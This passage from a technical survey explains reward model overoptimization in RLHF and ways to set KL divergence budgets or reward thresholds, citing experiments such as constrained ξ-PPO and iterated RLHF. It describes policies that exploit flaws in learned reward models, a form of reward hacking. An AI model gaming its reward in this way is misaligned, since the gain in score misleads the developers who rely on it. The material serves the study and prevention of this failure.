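The K term is the most any policy can gain from K nats of drift when rewards are normally distributed. The other term comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. The best of m draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 log m) above the average, so even with perfect use of the data, the gain grows very slowly with M.

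The useful budget is therefore about log(pM), and ten times as much data adds only 2.3 nats. With 300,000 comparisons, the formula gives a limit of 13.3 nats if every response is relevant to every prompt, and 6.4 nats if only one response in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula by training reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The labels compared responses to 1,000 prompts on code, mathematics and other topics. The formula fit the gold scores with an R² of 97% to 99%, better than linear or square-root growth in every setting. It held for best-of-n sampling and for policy tilting, which reweights responses by their learned reward.

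For a developer using PPO, the result is more useful as a growth rate than as a budget. Nobody knows p for a real dataset. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, so a PPO run limited to 13 nats might stop well before its peak. The bound levels off as K grows, which explains why extra drift stops helping but not why it makes answers worse. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, which the model scores unreliably.

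New comparisons are more valuable when they cover the responses that the policy now gives. In iterated RLHF, developers collect preferences on the latest policy's responses, retrain the reward model and optimize again. Gao and colleagues worked out what k such rounds would do if a and b stayed the same and the distances d added up:

R(d) = d · (a − b·log d + b·log k)

The best d is then k times larger, so the best total KL is k² times larger. In the illustration, four rounds would raise the best total KL from 55 nats to about 870 and quadruple the gold score. They expected the formula to break down at some number of rounds.

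Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, collecting preferences on 1,000 instructions each time. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, and training the reward model on the combined data from all rounds worked best. But for most methods, the gains diminished after the third round, and every design they tried still showed a little overoptimization after the fourth. They kept the KL coefficient fixed at 0.0001, so the experiment doesn't show how fast a budget should grow, but it suggests that a developer should measure the peak again after each retraining instead of relying on the k² rule.

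### Limiting the reward instead of the drift

A developer can also set the limit on the learned reward. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) looked for the reward at which true quality peaks, which they call the proxy point, and trained the policy to reach but not exceed it.

They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations, using two rewards. METEOR measures how closely the reply matches the one a person gave, counting synonyms as well as identical words. The intent reward is 1 if a classifier assigns the reply the same purpose as the human one, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise. For the gold score, they averaged six automatic measures of text quality and diversity. They chose these measures because the score rose and then fell as either reward increased, and they say it isn't meant to model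 human preferences. The experiment therefore tests a way of finding and using thresholds, but doesn't show whether people would prefer the resulting replies.

To find the proxy points, they trained with one reward at a time and no KL penalty, using five random seeds per reward. In these ten runs, the gold score rose and then fell, both as the reward increased and as KL increased.

Training on either the METEOR or the intent reward also changed the other, so the best level of METEOR depended on the level of intent. The researchers fitted a surface to the gold scores from all ten runs and took its highest point. This joint peak differed from the peaks found for each reward separately, and thresholds taken from it produced better policies. The constrained runs used thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

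They compared three ways to use the thresholds:

- minimize KL while keeping each reward at or above its threshold (μ-PPO)
- minimize KL while holding each reward exactly at its threshold (ξ-PPO)
- maximize the weighted sum of the rewards while keeping each at or below its threshold (All-PPO)

μ-PPO, ξ-PPO and All-PPO each adjust a multiplier for each reward during training. μ-PPO and ξ-PPO reached higher gold scores than ordinary PPO. ξ-PPO finished slightly ahead, probably because its multipliers can turn negative and push a reward back down, whereas μ-PPO let the intent reward drift above its threshold. All-PPO did worse, apparently because its multipliers oscillated. The multipliers also worked better with little or no momentum, which is consistent with the analysis by Sohrabi and colleagues.

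Training for three times as long affected ordinary PPO more than ξ-PPO. When the reward weights are fixed, the best choice of weights depends on when training stops, whereas a policy held at its thresholds is less likely to keep changing.

Moving both thresholds by 10% in either direction lowered the final gold score. With lower thresholds, the policy improved faster at first, because it met the easier targets early and could then reduce its KL, but it leveled off at a lower score. With higher thresholds, training raised the rewards without regard to KL, past the point where they were useful. The thresholds therefore had to be somewhat accurate, although a 10% change in reward isn't comparable to a 10% change in a divergence budget.

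The researchers also allowed PPO ten preliminary runs, which made the comparison fair in one respect. But they used those runs to choose the weights on the two rewards and kept the KL target at 0.5. The results favor thresholds over fixed weights, but they don't show that thresholds on reward beat a well-chosen KL budget.

Ten preliminary runs would take a lot of compute for a large model, so Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the thresholds within a single run. They used the Nelder–Mead method, which needs no gradients. With two thresholds, it keeps three candidate pairs and repeatedly tries to replace the worst pair with one on the far side of the other two. For each new pair, ξ-PPO trains the policy until it reaches those thresholds, and the code then measures the gold score.

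This single run took 256,000 steps and achieved strong gold scores, while the ten preliminary runs and the final run of ξ-PPO took about 1.4 million steps in total. However, the researchers had to start the search near the untrained model's scores, because thresholds chosen at random were often impossible to reach together, and they limited each pair of thresholds to at most an eighth of the run. One search they illustrate stopped at a local peak. They also caution that few pairs were feasible, so the starting candidates may well have included a reasonable one. More than two rewards would make the search harder.

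Dai and colleagues later tried ξ-PPO with a learned reward model in place of the two automatic rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model against reward models with 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model to compute the gold score. To set the threshold, they ran unconstrained PPO several times, noted the learned reward at which the gold score began to fall in each run, and chose the lowest value.

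The constraint kept the learned reward near the threshold, but the gold score kept changing and response lengths varied unpredictably. Many policies earn the same average learned reward, and their answers can differ greatly in quality. Dai and colleagues conclude that the learned reward alone may not be enough to show when overoptimization begins. They were testing ξ-PPO as a baseline for their own method and had replaced its smooth bound on the multiplier with simple clipping, so better tuning might have made training steadier. Better tuning would not have removed the ambiguity, which also affects a KL budget because many policies have the same KL.

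### Six ways to set a divergence budget

The methods below differ in how much they rely on a gold score and in how far their results carry over to other settings.

| Method | Data needed | Other policy sizes | Other reward models | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-score sweep | gold scores for checkpoints of a full-size run | possibly | no | untested |
| Small pilot run | gold scores for checkpoints of a small policy | mixed evidence | no | untested |
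| Best-of-n | gold scores for sampled responses, no training | possibly | no | untested |
| Value from earlier work | none | only in a similar setup | only in a similar setup | only in a similar setup |
| Level relative to the starting model | statistics of the reference policy | partly | no | partly |
| Schedule | gold scores during training, or a final budget from another method | depends on the final budget | depends on the final budget | depends on the final budget |

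A gold-score sweep is the most direct method. If the early-stopping result holds, the sweep needs only one run with little or no penalty, because that run's checkpoints trace the whole curve. Most of the cost is in the ratings. A developer needs about 2,100 comparisons per checkpoint to distinguish a 63% win rate from a 60% one at the usual level of confidence. Such fine distinctions matter less near the flat top of the curve, where checkpoints too similar to tell apart are about equally good.

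In robot tasks, equal changes in a limit can change the reward by very different amounts. In experiments by Spoor and colleagues, raising the cost limit from 10 to 25 more than tripled the reward on one navigation task, from 6.6 to 22.8, but left it at about 42 on another. The effect of equal changes also varies along the overoptimization curve. With the constants from the earlier illustration, raising the budget from 5 to 10 nats adds 0.09 to the gold score, while raising it from 50 to 55 adds less than 0.001. Each budget in a sweep should therefore be a fixed multiple of the one before. If that multiple is four, one of the budgets will be within a factor of two of the best one and, by the formula for the curve, will achieve at least 92% of the possible gain.

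A pilot run with a smaller policy takes less compute, and Gao and colleagues found some support for using one. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL, although the larger one gained less. But they compared only two sizes, and in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, the divergence that the Pythia runs could withstand without a reference penalty varied widely with model size. The pilot should also use the full-size reward model, because with a smaller one b would be larger and the gold score would peak at a lower KL. In the illustration, raising b from 0.10 to 0.12 cuts the best budget from 55 nats to 20.

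A developer can stop bad pilot runs early. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a rule that stops a trial when KL grows by more than a set proportion for several steps in a row, or when the reward keeps falling. This saves computation in a search over learning rates and similar settings, but a run that ends before the gold score peaks gives only a lower limit for the best budget.

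Best-of-n sampling requires no training. The developer draws many responses to each prompt from the reference policy, scores them with both reward models, and computes the average gold score of the best of n for every n up to the number drawn. The formula gives the KL at the peak, but this is a poor budget for PPO, which uses far more KL. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the relationship between learned reward and gold score was much more similar across the two methods. A developer could therefore record the learned reward at the best-of-n peak, run PPO until the policy first reaches that reward, and use the KL at that point as a provisional budget. PPO peaked at a somewhat higher gold score, so this budget would probably be too low, which is safer than too high.

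Copying a published value requires no tuning, but both setups must measure KL in the same way, and quality may not peak at that value. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, chose their target of 0.15 for comparability. Even if quality did peak there, the value would depend on the original reward model, whose errors determine where the gold score peaks.

Some entropy targets are a fraction of the starting model's entropy. This doesn't work for a KL budget, because KL starts at zero. A developer could instead set the budget as a share of the reference policy's entropy, which would allow more drift on open-ended prompts than on factual ones. For example, a 5% share would allow 0.05 nats per token where the reference policy has an entropy of 1 nat, and 0.005 where it has an entropy of 0.1. This rule adapts to the model and the prompts but not to the quality of the reward model, so the developer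 would still have to find the right percentage for each reward model.

A schedule raises the budget in steps during training. If the gold score depends only on the KL reached, the schedule won't improve the policy at any given KL. But holding the policy at each budget lets the developer collect enough ratings before allowing more drift, and return to the previous checkpoint if the gold score falls. Used this way, the schedule is a gold-score sweep within the final training run, much like the Nelder–Mead search for reward thresholds. A schedule fixed in advance avoids the need for these ratings, but its final budget is untested.
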